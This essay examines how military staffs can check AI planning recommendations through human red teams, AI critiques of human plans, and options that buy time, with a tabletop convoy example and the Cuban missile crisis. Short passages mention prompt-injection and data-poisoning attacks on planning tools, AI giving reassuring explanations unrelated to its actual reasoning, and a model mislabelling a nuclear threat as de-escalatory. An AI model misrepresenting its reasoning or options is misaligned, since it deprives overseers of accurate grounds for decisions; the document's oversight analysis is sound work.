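Of the prompts that Elbaum and Panter tested, the one to reflect on unwanted adversary responses is the best candidate for a default, because both hawks and doves would want that analysis. An instruction to favour de-escalation, or to show resolve, is better as a labelled option. The software could run the question with each instruction and show the two answers side by side. If both recommend a blockade, the instruction made no difference. If one recommends a blockade and the other recommends talks, the staff can see that the advice depends on a judgement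 about the opponent or about acceptable risk. Leaders could still pick the answer they preferred, but they would at least know there was a choice.

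## Can a human red team catch faults in an AI recommendation?

Someone has to find out which answer rests on bad evidence, even when a tool displays its instructions and offers a second answer for comparison. The officers who asked the question may have written the prompt, and they want to finish the plan. A human red team assigns the check to people from outside the planning group. The US armed forces have used such teams for about twenty years, almost always on plans that people wrote.

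### What a red team does

The US Joint Chiefs of Staff described the role of a red team in Joint Doctrine Note 1-16, *Command Red Team*, in May 2016. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Red Teams Needed to Critique Military Operations*, a red team under the note should challenge assumptions, counter groupthink (a group's tendency to agree too easily) and help the staff see a problem from other points of view. The team should be separate from the intelligence staff in organisation, location and thinking, and its reports should go through a different chain of approval even when both study the same question. The note isn't binding, so a commander can ignore this guidance.

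The *Red Team Handbook*, from the University of Foreign Military and Cultural Studies, the Army's former school for red teams, opens with an imaginary planning meeting that goes smoothly. The planners have similar training and settle on what they think the leader wants, but the plan fails. Perhaps a junior person knew of a problem but was afraid to contradict someone senior. The handbook lists nearly fifty techniques for bringing such problems into the open.

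The U.S. Marine Corps' *Marine Corps Planning Process* (2026) assigns some of these techniques to particular planning steps. In a key assumptions check, the team questions each assumption behind a conclusion. In a premortem, the team imagines that the plan has already failed and works backwards to the likely causes. A devil's advocate argues against the favoured plan. In "four ways of seeing", the team describes how each side views itself and the other.

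Many commands also have a red cell, which plays the enemy. In *Who Stress-Tests U.S. War Plans?*, Gerber (2026) points out that a plan can do well against a simulated enemy and still rest on a false assumption about supplies or an ally's army. If the people who designed the wargame share that assumption, no enemy move will expose it.

In the AI industry, "red teaming" usually means attacking the software. Testers try to make a model produce harmful text, reveal secrets or obey instructions hidden in a document. A tool could withstand every such attack and still recommend an operation that requires more fuel than is available. Testing the software and critiquing the plan can both help when an enemy plants a false report in the tool's files. Engineers can test how easily such a report changes the tool's output, and a plan's critics might notice that the whole recommendation depends on that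 one report.

### Rise and decline

The American teams grew out of the failures that followed the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Planners had overestimated the Iraqi security forces and had not foreseen that purging members of the ruling Baath Party could feed an insurgency. The Army founded its red-team school at Fort Leavenworth, Kansas, in 2004 (2005 by the school's own account). Within a decade many regional and functional commands had red teams, and an Army handbook reposted by OODA Loop reports them at levels down to the brigade.

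Gerber, now a researcher at RAND, served on the red team at US Central Command in 2012 and 2013. At the time, the command's plans assumed that Afghan forces could keep the Taliban from taking over after the international mission ended, and that Bashar al-Assad's government in Syria would soon fall. The red team disputed both assumptions. The Taliban took Kabul in 2021, and Assad stayed in power until late 2024.

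The planners accepted that the red team might be right, but their plans stayed much the same because they had no procedure for writing an alternative plan without an order and no duty to show alternatives to the decision-makers. This suggests that finding a fault isn't enough to get a plan changed. However, this is a former member's account of two successes, so we can't tell from it how often the team raised false alarms.

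According to Oren's *Maximize Your Returns* (2026), the Army withdrew the school's funding in October 2021 and spent the $2.5 million on other priorities. Many commands kept their red cells but closed the teams that examined their own reasoning. Britain was moving in the opposite direction, at least in its official guidance. The UK Ministry of Defence had published a third edition of its *Red Teaming Handbook* (2021) that June.

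In publications for military officers this year, Gerber and Oren called for reversing the decline of American red teaming. Gerber wants every planner to have basic training in testing assumptions, perhaps only two hours for beginners, and wants permanent red teams in commands that plan continuously, such as those for Europe and the Indo-Pacific. Staffs would audit a plan's assumptions at every review and make an extra check whenever a forecast moved against one of them. Oren, a lieutenant colonel who commands an Army Reserve careers battalion, wants the Army to reopen the red-team school and place trained people in divisions, brigades and battalions. In September 2024, an Army database listed only 235 posts for qualified red-team members across the active Army, the National Guard and the Reserve.

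Oren's evidence that red teams improve results is thin. Oren credits red-team methods with the deception before the Normandy landings and with the 1989 invasion of Panama, both long before the Army taught the subject. The case for reviving the teams rests more on plans that went wrong without them, and no one can test whether a red team would have changed those results.

### Taking one recommendation apart

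The Marine Corps wrote its techniques for plans made by people, but a team can adapt them to AI recommendations. Suppose a rival's coast guard has begun to stop cargo ships bound for an allied island. The government's planning tool recommends that the navy escort a convoy of tankers there in five days. It estimates a 10% chance that the rival will fire on the escorts, and it gives two main reasons for going: the island has nine days of fuel left, and the rival backed down in two similar incidents.

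The red team starts with the commander's original question and the staff's files, but not the tool's answer. Each of its five members writes down a preferred course of action, the estimated chance of shooting, and the fact most likely to change their mind. The estimates run from 15% to 40%, and two members would rather supply the island by air.

They then read the recommendation and list everything that must be true for it to succeed. The tool lists one assumption, that the rival's captains will obey orders from their capital, but leaves out the plan's need for civilian crews and insurers who are willing to send tankers into a dispute. The team notes beside each assumption what happens to the plan if it is false. Without insurance there may be no convoy, so somebody calls the shipping companies that afternoon.

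The team next traces each important claim to a document. The figure of nine days of fuel comes from a port report written before rationing began on the island, and the current figure is sixteen. In one of the two earlier incidents, the rival did back down, but only after the ally had privately given up a fishing claim. If the team can't find a document for a claim, it marks the claim as supplied by the model.

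The team also asks the tool again in fresh sessions, so that earlier answers don't influence later ones. Rewording the question or reordering the options shouldn't change the recommendation, but in several of these runs the tool recommends supply by air. The team then changes facts that should affect the answer. When it corrects the fuel figure to sixteen days, the tool still recommends sending the convoy in five, so the shortage probably didn't determine the date. When the team adds that the rival's fleet has put to sea, the estimated chance of shooting rises only from 10% to 11%. Either there is a good reason to discount the fleet, which the tool should be able to state, or the estimate has little to do with the facts.

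A handful of reruns can fail to show that a tool's recommendation varies. If the tool would choose differently in 20% of runs, the chance that five runs all give the usual answer is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. With twenty runs, it is about 1%. Twenty runs take very little compute, so there is no reason to stop at five.

One member then writes the memo that the rival's naval chief might hand to the rival's leader. In that memo, the escorts are the same ships that practised landings last summer, and the convoy may be bringing marines to garrison the island. The rival might shoot because it fears a landing. Neither past incident involved such ships, so both are poor guides to this one.

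Finally, the team gives the commander a single page. Three members would now support the convoy if ships without landing craft escorted it, and they put the chance of shooting at 15%. Two still oppose it and put the chance at 35%. The page gives both figures because the team's average of 23% would hide the dispute. It also names the intelligence that could settle it. The planners have to answer in writing. Gerber recommends a similar rule, modelled on the intelligence agencies' analytic standards, which would require red-team findings to reach the commander and planners to record why they set any aside.

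Real cases will be less tidy than this example, because whoever invented it chose which faults to include. A real team could spend the whole day on the fuel figure and never consider the landing ships.

### Playing a critic and being one

Research on groups gives some support to writing down separate views first. Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002), in *Productive Conflict in Group Decision Making*, put 201 employees and managers into groups of three. In some groups, all three members preferred the same option at the start, and in others one member preferred a different one. Some groups also used a devil's advocate. Groups tend to look for information that supports the option they already favour, and genuine disagreement did more to prevent this than devil's advocacy.

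*Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) also found real dissent more useful than role-played dissent. One plausible reason is that colleagues know the devil's advocate doesn't mean it, so they feel less need to reconsider. These were short experiments on civilian problems, with no AI involved, and they don't show that a devil's advocate is useless. But they give the commander a good reason to choose critics who have doubts of their own, such as the two members who wanted to supply the island by air, over people ordered to object.

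A red team might find it easier to challenge a plan recommended by an AI, since no colleague's pride is at stake. That advantage would disappear once the commander had endorsed the plan in front of the staff.

### What staffs did with AI

The closest military evidence comes from exercises at two American staff colleges. *AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) describes a wargame at the Army War College on 18 July 2025. One team could use Donovan, a Scale AI product that ran GPT-4o on a classified network. The organisers discouraged the team from using it at first because of earlier experience. The players asked it for a solution as soon as they had permission.

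Donovan's plan looked sound but ignored limits on resources. The players noticed this thirty minutes into the game, and one of them replied, "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf believe the delay in changing the plan nearly cost the team the game. The players did catch the fault, but late, and even then one of them treated the machine's approval as an argument for the plan. The episode also shows that the players needed a plan of their own to compare with Donovan's, and that keeping the tool closed for a while isn't enough.

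At the Marine Corps Command and Staff College, a small number of students had access to a language model in four planning exercises during 2024 and 2025. Chapa and Cantu (2025), in *Human-Machine Planning*, report that the students used it mostly early on, to analyse the mission, and mostly on subjects outside their own expertise. An artillery officer was much keener to consult it when the exercise made him a logistics or information planner. In the largest exercise, where many students worked in their own fields, they felt less need for the model and often found its answers redundant.

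Using a chatbot is a sensible way to learn an unfamiliar subject, but it means that people rely on the model where they are least able to spot its mistakes. A red team should therefore find out who wrote each part of a plan and with what help. If an artillery officer wrote the logistics section with a chatbot, for example, the red team should send that section to a logistician.

Neither college ran a controlled trial. Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence anecdotal, and Chapa and Cantu had only surveys and records of how often students used the tool. Experiments on individuals are more rigorous, and in several of them people followed a machine's wrong advice although they had the means to check it.

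Nobody seems to have directly tested whether a trained red team can catch faults in AI advice. Such a test wouldn't be hard to run. Researchers could give twenty teams the same set of recommendations, some sound and some with a planted fault, such as an outdated figure or an ally's unstated refusal. Half the teams would write down their own view before seeing the recommendations. The researchers would count the faults each team caught and the sound recommendations it rejected, because a team could catch every fault by rejecting everything.

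### Too little time, too few people

Commanders' most common complaint about red teams is that they slow planning down. Gerber replies that a bad assumption does less harm if it is discovered in the briefing room than on the battlefield. This is right for a war plan that a staff revises every year, but less convincing for a Marine expeditionary unit, which must be able to start a mission within six hours of receiving it.

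According to the U.S. Marine Corps, rapid planning works only if the unit has rehearsed its procedures and studied the likely missions beforehand. A red team can prepare in the same way, by testing months before a crisis how the tool responds to changed wording, which assumptions it tends to leave out and which facts it ignores. Within the six-hour deadline, the team might have time only to write down its own estimate, trace the most important claim to its source and rerun the question with one fact changed.

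The tools also save time that staffs could use to criticize the plan. The brigade at Fort Polk had its first draft of an order thirty minutes after the plans officer finished talking. If a staff saves half a day and gives the red team two hours of it, it still finishes the plan sooner than before. A commander who uses all the saved time to move faster should recognize that this is a choice about risk.

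### Keeping the critics independent

A red team relies on the commander whose plans it criticises to provide its people and access. Armed Forces Journal's *A better way to use red teams* describes a command that had Defense Intelligence Agency funding for four red-team posts. The commander gave two of them to the intelligence directorate for other work, then filled out the team with one person each from operations, logistics and plans. This broadened the team's knowledge, but it also meant that several members had to criticise the work of the offices they came from.

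Doctrine can weaken a team too. Armed Forces Journal's *Don't box in the red team* (2012) warned, before the joint note existed, that official guidance might reduce red teams to imitating the enemy and the local population, and so end independent criticism. The note insisted that red teams be independent of the intelligence staff, but Oren finds that most now sit inside intelligence sections and that their members typically have no red-team training.

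Critics of an AI recommendation also need to be independent of the tool. If they ask the same model to list the weaknesses of its own plan, they may get a fluent list that leaves out whatever the model missed the first time. The supplier shouldn't choose or pay the critics either. The staff should write the team's question before reading the tool's answer. A question like "When should the convoy sail?" presupposes the tool's conclusion that it should sail, and separate note-taking won't correct that. The team needs the commander's guidance as it stood before anyone opened the software.

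Some organisations keep a red team mainly so that they can say they have one. A ministry can check for this by counting how many plans changed after a critique and reading the reasons planners gave for leaving the others unchanged.

### A plan with no priorities

Some faults are hard to find because the plan contains no false statement. In *AI Is Being Misunderstood as a Breakthrough in Planning. It's Not*, Denzel (2026), a Marine planner at US Forces Japan, draws on the command's daily use of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet through the Maven system. Denzel found that the model produced orderly plans with evenly weighted objectives. Such a plan looks complete, but nobody has decided which objective to give up if there aren't enough ships, money or time for all of them.

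The convoy recommendation could easily have this weakness. Suppose it lists three aims: keep the island supplied, reassure the ally and avoid escalation. If a coast guard cutter blocks the channel, the escort's captain must either turn back or push through, and neither choice achieves all three. A plan that ranks the aims equally leaves that decision to the captain. A red team can expose the gap by inventing a shortage or a conflict between aims and asking the planners which aim takes priority.

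Denzel suggests using the model's speed for the same purpose. The planners in Japan had it describe their command's role in several different ways. Each version was coherent but failed somewhere, usually because it subordinated one of the command's jobs to another. After seeing these failures, the planners advised the commander to accept three separate roles, each with its own missions, instead of looking for a single description. This is one planner's account of one headquarters, and no outsider has judged whether the result was better. But the method takes little time and is more useful to a commander than three polished plans that differ only in wording.

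### Advice too clever to explain

All these checks assume that people can judge the advice. Hill and Blair (2025) argue in *Alien Oracles* that people can't judge the best advice, because advanced AI will find strategies that no human would. It detects patterns people miss and can practise against itself without copying human habits. The more original the strategy, the harder it will be for a commander to understand. If the commander asks for an explanation, the AI may give a reassuring one that has little to do with how it reached its answer. The commander must then either act on the advice without understanding it or risk losing to an enemy who acts on such advice.

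Experts can mistake a sound decision for an error. When the program AlphaGo played Move 37 against the Go champion Lee Sedol, experts first took it for a mistake. In the Vicksburg campaign of 1863, Ulysses Grant cut his army loose from its supply lines. His subordinate William Sherman expected disaster, but the plan worked.

Go is a poor model for a crisis. It has fixed rules, both players see the whole board, and a program can play itself millions of times and learn who won. Nobody has a simulator that can show whether a government would have backed down. Grant's plan is a better comparison, but it supports using a red team more than Hill and Blair allow. Sherman's objection was about supply, and a staff could have examined it without knowing how Grant got the idea, by estimating how much food the army could carry and how much it could take from the countryside. Similarly, a red team can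 find out whether the tankers have insurance without following a model's calculations.

In place of explanations, Hill and Blair propose a check borrowed from artillery, where a mission proceeds only if independent calculations of the firing data match. Several separately developed AIs would study the same problem. If they agreed, the recommendation would go to the commander, and if they disagreed, people would investigate.

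Comparing the answers of separate AIs would catch some accidents, such as one model misreading a map. But strategy, unlike firing data, has no single correct answer, and models trained on much the same writing can make the same mistake. The check also fits poorly with the argument for using it. Separate AIs are likely to disagree about a strategy as strange as Grant's, so the most original advice would go to the people who supposedly can't understand it. Sherman followed Grant because he knew and trusted him, and no planning tool has earned that trust by winning a campaign.

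Hill and Blair are right that a red team that rejects whatever it can't follow will sometimes reject a winning plan. How much this matters depends on what happens if the plan is bad. Staff can try a puzzling plan for moving supplies on a small scale and watch the result. They can't test a first strike that way, so a commander should accept the risk of missing a brilliant idea.

### When AI criticises the human plan

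A staff can also reverse the roles and have the AI attack a plan that people wrote. At a workshop at the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, Chivvis and Kavanagh asked technology and regional experts to work through an imaginary Chinese blockade of Taiwan with a hypothetical AI assistant. In *How AI Might Affect Decisionmaking in a National Security Crisis* (2024), they concluded that AI could break up groupthink if it challenged the preferred strategy or raised options that the group had missed.

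The workshop experts also saw how an AI assistant could make groupthink worse. One compared an AI at a National Security Council meeting to having Henry Kissinger at the table. If everyone believes its judgment is best, its criticism ends the discussion. But the experts themselves wanted to know how the assistant worked before they would rely on it, which slowed them down. Hill and Blair cite the workshop as evidence that leaders hesitate to act on AI advice, but the participants weren't leaders and the assistant was hypothetical.

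The reversed arrangement has an advantage because a bad objection does less harm than a bad recommendation. If the AI wrongly claims that the port is too shallow for the tankers, the staff loses five minutes checking a chart. People also keep practising planning, and their own draft is the first thing they see. The executive officer at Fort Polk already used AI this way, to produce awkward questions about the plan.

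The evidence is mixed on whether AI finds the important faults. Wilcox and Metcalf describe another exercise at the Army War College, on 1 July 2025, in which a class of Army strategists wrote a policy response to a Chinese cyberattack. Their final proposal was far less aggressive than the AI's initial recommendation. But they left out Taiwan throughout the exercise, and the AI never raised it. A human facilitator noticed the omission at the end.

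Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that such models can't raise a consideration that is missing from the material they are given, and that no prompt would help. One exercise with GPT-4o is far too little to support that. Taiwan is a widely discussed subject, and they don't report that anyone asked the model what the students had overlooked. The students also missed the consideration. The exercise does show that an AI helping with a proposal won't necessarily point out the proposal's most serious gap without being asked.

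Other trials had mixed results. Oren cites a test by the Marine Corps Forces Reserve, published in 2023, in which ChatGPT acted as the red team in a wargame. Its early recommendations were sound, but they didn't form a coherent strategy. That matters much less for criticism, where each objection can stand alone, than for playing an enemy. In the Taiwan Strait game at George Mason University, GPT-4 proposed worthwhile measures that the human players had overlooked. All these models are old, and current ones should find more. None of the trials compared plans that an AI had critiqued with plans that it hadn't.

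Chapa and Cantu want planning teams to compare their work with the AI's at set points, including when they weigh courses of action and assess risk, because their students otherwise turned to one another and forgot about the tool. Set points would make the critique routine, but the staff also needs a way to rank the model's objections, because a model asked for objections will always supply some, even when the plan is good. The staff can test how useful the objections are by giving the model a few old plans with known outcomes, disguised so that it doesn't recognise them, and checking whether it lists the fault that mattered near the top.

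It also matters which agency owns the critic. Chivvis and Kavanagh expect AI systems to reflect the assumptions of the agency that builds them, and the Pentagon has more money to build them than the State Department does. A critic owned by the Pentagon may catch that a convoy has too few escorts but miss that nobody has talked to the rival's ambassador. Diplomats should be able to question the critic themselves and add their objections to the page that reaches the president.

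## Can AI propose options that buy time?

A leader who distrusts a recommendation may follow it anyway if the only alternative presented is to do nothing. An option that buys time gives the leader another choice. Stopping an opponent's ships at sea, for example, postpones the irreversible step of bombing the port and lets the government decide later whether to take it. Doing nothing also postpones the decision, but the government may lose its later choices while it waits.

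Software that detects an attack sooner gives leaders more time but no new options. In *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, an article for the British think tank Chatham House, Messmer (2025) suggests that AI in early-warning systems could leave leaders more time to decide and de-escalate. A false alarm would undo that benefit by forcing them to decide how to respond to an attack that isn't happening. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five American missiles that didn't exist. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, doubted that the United States would attack with only five, knew that the system was new, and didn't report an attack. He received an official reprimand for breaking protocol, so the option that avoided the danger wasn't in his instructions.

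### Ways to buy time

CSIS's *We Need More Off-Ramps for Nuclear Crises* uses "off-ramp" to mean a way for both sides to back away from escalation without losing face. Some off-ramps end a crisis. In January 2020, after the United States killed the Iranian general Qasem Soleimani and Iran attacked an American base in Iraq, both governments gave their publics a flattering account of events and escalated no further. Other off-ramps only pause a crisis, and CSIS thinks providing that pause may now be their most important function.

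Private messages let leaders test an offer without committing to it publicly. President John F. Kennedy and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev exchanged letters during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, but their cables took hours to arrive, and the two governments agreed to set up a hotline the next year. A mediator can propose terms that neither side wants to propose itself. During the 1999 Kargil War between India and Pakistan, President Bill Clinton persuaded the Pakistani prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, to withdraw his forces. Later reports suggest that Sharif hadn't known how far the crisis had escalated, so Clinton may have given him information as well as a way to withdraw.

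Inspections can establish facts that a government would otherwise have to guess. According to the State Department's *Minutes of the 506th Meeting of the National Security Council*, Secretary of State Dean Rusk wanted United Nations teams to inspect all missile activity in Cuba. A reversible alert readies forces without sending them anywhere, which gives the government more time to decide because the forces could act sooner. A limited blockade stops only some goods, so the government can tighten it later. With a staged deadline, a government takes a mild step now and announces that it will take a harsher one on a fixed date unless the opponent complies.

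### The blockade of Cuba

On 16 October 1962 Kennedy learned that the Soviet Union was secretly installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. Most of his advisers at first expected to need an air strike. According to *The Limits of Coercive Diplomacy* (George, Hall and Simons), intelligence specialists thought the missiles would be ready to fire in about ten days, and Kennedy decided to use that time. He kept the discovery secret for six days while a small group argued about what to do. In an interview that December (The American Presidency Project, *Television and Radio Interview*, 1962), he said that if they had had to act in the first 24 hours, they probably wouldn't have chosen "as prudently as we finally did". Secrecy was the first measure that gave him time, and it had the fewest drawbacks.

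The JFK Library's *Minutes of the 505th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1962) record the main argument, which took place on 20 October. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, proposed a blockade followed by negotiation. He admitted that removing the missiles this way would take a long time, cause serious political trouble at home and perhaps make the country look weaker. But he argued that it would cause the least trouble with allies and avoid a sudden attack, which might provoke a Soviet response and lead to general war. General Maxwell Taylor, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wanted an air strike within days. He said this was the last chance to destroy the missiles, because the Soviets would soon camouflage them. McNamara answered that a strike would destroy two-thirds of them at best.

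Kennedy chose the blockade, which his government called a quarantine, and ordered the air force to be ready to strike in three days. Some advisers wanted the blockade to stop oil as well as weapons. Kennedy preferred to delay that, possibly for as long as a week, which left him another step to take before bombing.

The administration then used the blockade to give Khrushchev time too. A New York Review of Books essay on the transcripts of Kennedy's secret recordings describes how Kennedy moved the blockade line from 800 miles to 500 on the British ambassador's advice, so that Soviet captains would reach it later. The navy picked a harmless freighter for its first inspection. On 25 October the ships carrying missiles turned back.

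The delay gave the Soviets more time to prepare the missiles for firing. On 20 October the CIA told the council that 16 missiles were operational and could be fired about 18 hours after an order. An intelligence report of 28 October, in a State Department (1962) collection, estimated that all 24 medium-range launchers were fully operational and could fire within six to eight hours. Some advisers had also hoped that a blockade would keep out the nuclear warheads, but the first had landed on 4 October, according to The New York Review of Books, and only the longer-range missiles had yet to arrive. The warheads also made the alternative, an air strike, more dangerous than the advisers knew, because it would have left at least a third of the missiles on an island that already had warheads for them.

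The blockade couldn't remove missiles that were already in Cuba, which George and colleagues see as the critical gap in the planning. McNamara had argued that a blockade would "maintain the options", but its supporters had no specific plan for turning it into a withdrawal. Kennedy improvised one at the end of the week. On 27 October his brother Robert told the Soviet ambassador that an agreement was urgent. The president also offered a conditional promise not to invade Cuba and a private assurance that American missiles would soon leave Turkey. Khrushchev accepted the next day. A staff that proposes a pause should therefore write down how it will use the time, because a future president may not improvise as successfully.

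The blockade was also less controllable than it looked from Washington. American forces harassed Soviet submarines near the quarantine line with signalling depth charges, and each submarine carried a nuclear torpedo. National Security Archive (2024) counts this among the flashpoints that top officials mostly didn't know about. On the night of 27 October, the captain of the submarine B-59 could have used his torpedo against the American ships, according to an eyewitness account published by the National Security Archive. Dean Acheson, a former secretary of state who had favoured an air strike, still believed in 1969 that the blockade had succeeded only through remarkable luck, and one case can't prove him wrong. The case does show that even when a president can reverse a measure, a submarine crew's response to it may be irreversible.

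### When is waiting worth the cost?

Suppose a government receives a warning of attack that is 60% likely to be true. Acting at once leads to a loss of 20 if the warning is true and 100 if it is false, because the government then starts a war with an opponent that had planned no attack. The expected loss is 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 100 = 52.

Suppose the government can instead wait for a reliable answer. It loses the same 20 plus an additional loss from the delay, *d*, if the warning is true, and nothing if the warning is false. The expected loss from waiting is 0.6 × (20 + *d*) = 12 + 0.6*d*, which is below 52 as long as *d* is less than about 67. Waiting would therefore be the better choice even if the delay raised the loss from a real attack from 20 to 86.

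This limit falls quickly as the warning becomes more certain. For a probability *p*, waiting is better when *d* is less than 100(1 − *p*)/*p*. At 90%, the limit is only 11. A government relying on a badly calibrated tool that reports 90% when the true figure is 60% would therefore attack in many cases where it should have waited.

New information is rarely perfect, though. The government may wait and then ignore a real attack, so the calculation also needs a cost for that, say 150. Suppose the information is right 80% of the time, whether or not an attack is coming, and the government acts on it. The expected cost of waiting is then 0.6 × [0.8 × (20 + *d*) + 0.2 × 150] + 0.4 × 0.2 × 100, or 35.6 + 0.48*d*. The limit on *d* drops to 34, about half what it was.

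| How often the new information is right | Waiting is better if the delay costs less than |
|---|---|
| 100% | 67 |
| 90% | 52 |
| 80% | 34 |
| 70% | 11 |
| 60% | no benefit from waiting |

Before recommending a pause, a tool should specify what the government expects to learn during it and from whom. A day's delay is worth a lot if a reconnaissance aircraft will photograph the missile sites that afternoon, but little if the only new evidence will be a statement from the other side's foreign ministry.

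The example also assumes that waiting is harmless if the warning is false. The submarines off Cuba show that it may do harm even then, because forces on alert can start a war themselves. If the pause does the same amount of harm whether the warning is true or false, the limit falls from 67 to 40.

The answer depends most on how vulnerable the government's forces are. If an attack during the delay would destroy its missiles, *d* might be 90. The expected loss from waiting would then be 66, and acting at once would be better. If the missiles are on submarines that the enemy can't find, *d* might be 5 and the expected loss from waiting 15. The same 60% warning can therefore justify either acting at once or waiting, depending on where the government put its missiles years earlier.

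### Lengthening the time before a crisis

Several proposals aim to make waiting less risky. *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear Use by Increasing Leadership Decision Time*, Andreasen's paper for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American organisation that works to reduce nuclear dangers, proposes that the United States and Russia stop keeping nuclear missiles ready for immediate launch, beginning with those in silos. Because the location of these missiles is fixed, a leader who receives a warning may have only minutes to "use them or lose them", and a launched missile can't be recalled. Russia might object that the change would favour the United States if submarines stayed ready, so both countries could also promise to keep their submarines farther from their targets.

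Andreasen's other steps are talks on crisis management, a ban on land-based intermediate-range missiles in Europe, an agreement not to hack nuclear command and warning systems, and a review by each nuclear state of its own safeguards. The American review would consider devices that destroy a missile after launch. These would make a launch partly reversible, but an enemy who learned how to trigger them could also disarm the missile.

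None of these steps depends on AI, and several need an opponent's agreement. CSIS likewise says that governments should arrange communication before they need it. It suggests bringing China into the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, through which the United States and Russia exchange notifications. Russia used that channel to warn Washington before firing Oreshnik ballistic missiles at Ukraine. CSIS also suggests that European states could mediate more often, but it thinks domestic politics is the harder obstacle for many leaders. India and Pakistan each claimed victory after their May 2025 ceasefire, which made it easier to stop fighting but may encourage nationalists in the next crisis.

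The European Leadership Network, a group of current and former leaders, has looked at how people use the time they have. *Towards a better understanding of human bias in nuclear decision-making* (Pogrebna and Paul, 2026) describes a workshop where groups played the same simulated nuclear crisis three times. The first round had no disruptive technology, and the second added deepfakes, cyber disruption and AI-generated misinformation. In the third, software also warned the groups where bias might affect a decision they were about to make, but it made no recommendations. Participants trusted the AI when it supported their views and dismissed it when it didn't.

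The workshop can't show whether the warnings improved decisions, because every group had already played the crisis twice before receiving them. It did show that several participants assumed experienced leaders could always adjust their actions finely enough to avoid an unintended war. Pogrebna and Paul call this the illusion of control, and it is a good reason to ask who else could escalate during a pause, including a single submarine captain.

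### Asking a tool for a pause

Planning software is unlikely to rank a pause highly unless its designers or users make buying time one of its criteria. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (2026) describes a system that compares plans by criteria such as probability of success, estimated damage and reliability. A surprise attack could score well on all three and wouldn't lose points for being irreversible.

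The options that go into the comparison matter just as much. Peters wants commanders to give a model a series of strike options and ask which would most likely end the conflict and which would most likely provoke a full nuclear response. The comparison is useful, but every option in it is a strike. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* warns that commanders under pressure may receive lists of responses that leave out more creative human solutions.

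The wording of the request can help. As the Modern War Institute's *Shared Understanding at Machine Speed* points out, asking an AI for "the best course of action" skips the work of framing the problem, identifying assumptions and assessing risk. A staff could instead ask which decision is irreversible, by what date the government must make it, and what sets that date. It could then request at least one option of each kind, from a private message to a staged deadline. For each option, it could ask how much time the option gains, how to undo it, what it puts at risk and what happens when the time runs out.

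The island in the red-team example has sixteen days of fuel left, and a rival coast guard is stopping its cargo ships. If a convoy needs six days from order to delivery, the government can wait until day 10 to order it, even if it does nothing else. A good answer from the tool might look like this.

| Option | Last day to order the convoy | How to undo it | Main exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | Day 10 | Nothing to undo | The rival can bring up more ships |
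| Load the tankers but keep them in port | Day 13 | Unload them | The rival may fear a landing |
| Fly in five days' worth of fuel | Day 15 | Stop the flights | The rival may threaten the aircraft |
| Put neutral inspectors on the cargo ships | Open, while ships get through | Withdraw them | The rival must consent |
| Announce that the convoy sails in two days | Day 2 | Back down in public | The government's credibility |

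Loading the tankers cuts the convoy's preparation from six days to three, so the government can wait three more days to decide, although loading alone brings no fuel to the island. Combined with the flights, it moves the last date for a decision to day 18. The public announcement gives up eight days that the government already has, even though it resembles a staged deadline. A deadline gains time only if the alternative is to act at once, as it was for Kennedy.

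The staff could have the tool discard any option that would rule out a later choice the leader wants to keep, then sort the rest by time gained and show the exposure beside each. A single overall score would hide how much weight each factor received.

Someone also has to check how the tool describes its options. Jensen and colleagues print an answer from their nuclear benchmark in which Gemini recommends that the United States threaten China with nuclear weapons, and describes this as "preserving options for de-escalation". If China ignored the threat, the president would have to carry it out or back down publicly, so it would be hard to call the threat reversible, even though it stops short of war.

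In Payne's simulated crises, a model had to justify each action against its own forecast of the opponent's move. If it acted below the forecast level, it had to explain why this was the best strategy. Otherwise, it had to explain why it accepted the risk. A similar rule could help here by requiring a planning tool to explain, for each irreversible option, why the government can't wait a day before taking it.

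### No direct test

Nobody seems to have published a test of whether AI can find good time-buying options, or whether leaders who receive them make better decisions. The indirect evidence is mixed. When models could propose options outside the nuclear benchmark's menu, a few suggested a milder step before a forceful one, but Payne's models never used the concessions available to them. Elbaum and Panter made simulated nations less violent with a prompt about de-escalation, but reducing violence isn't the same as finding a pause that keeps a forceful option available.

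Most experiments don't let the model wait. In a maritime crisis from *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025), a rival has occupied disputed islands and the model must negotiate, match the rival's forces or escalate. Negotiating secures half a point of territory for certain, matching has a 50% chance of one point, and escalating has a 25% chance of two. All three are worth half a point on average, so the choice is a good test of the model's attitude to risk. But the model has no option to delay the decision by a day and send a patrol aircraft in the meantime.

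Software can generate alternatives quickly. *Autonomous generation of different courses of action in mechanized combat operations* (2025) reports that a program could search for and evaluate better plans during a ground battle, fast enough to help commanders in some situations. It could do this because a simulation scored each plan, but no comparable simulation can score a message to a mediator.

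Researchers could fairly easily build a direct test from the calculation above. They could write pairs of crises that differ only in how risky it is to delay, with the government's missiles safe at sea in one and exposed in silos in the other. They could also vary how reliable the next piece of intelligence will be. These simplified cases have a right answer, which is rare in strategy. A tool that always or never recommended waiting would do badly. The researchers could then give the tool's options to half of a group of officers and see whether that half chose better than the rest.

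### What the opponent does with the time

An opponent can use a delay to its advantage. In Cuba, more missiles became ready every few days, and in the Taiwan Strait game, the China team read two turns of American caution as permission to seize islands. A good pause therefore restrains the opponent as well. On 20 October, Rusk sought an immediate freeze on the missile sites, verified by United Nations observers, which would have removed almost all the danger of waiting. But such a freeze needs the host country's consent, and Fidel Castro rejected on-site supervision even after Khrushchev had agreed to remove the missiles.

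Surveillance is a weaker substitute, but it doesn't need the opponent's consent. Kennedy argued for the blockade partly because the government would know within a day or two whether work on the missiles had stopped. In his December interview, he also said that daily flights over Cuba at 200 feet had helped persuade the Soviets to take their bombers home. A plan for a pause should list the signs that the opponent is exploiting it and specify how the government will respond to them.

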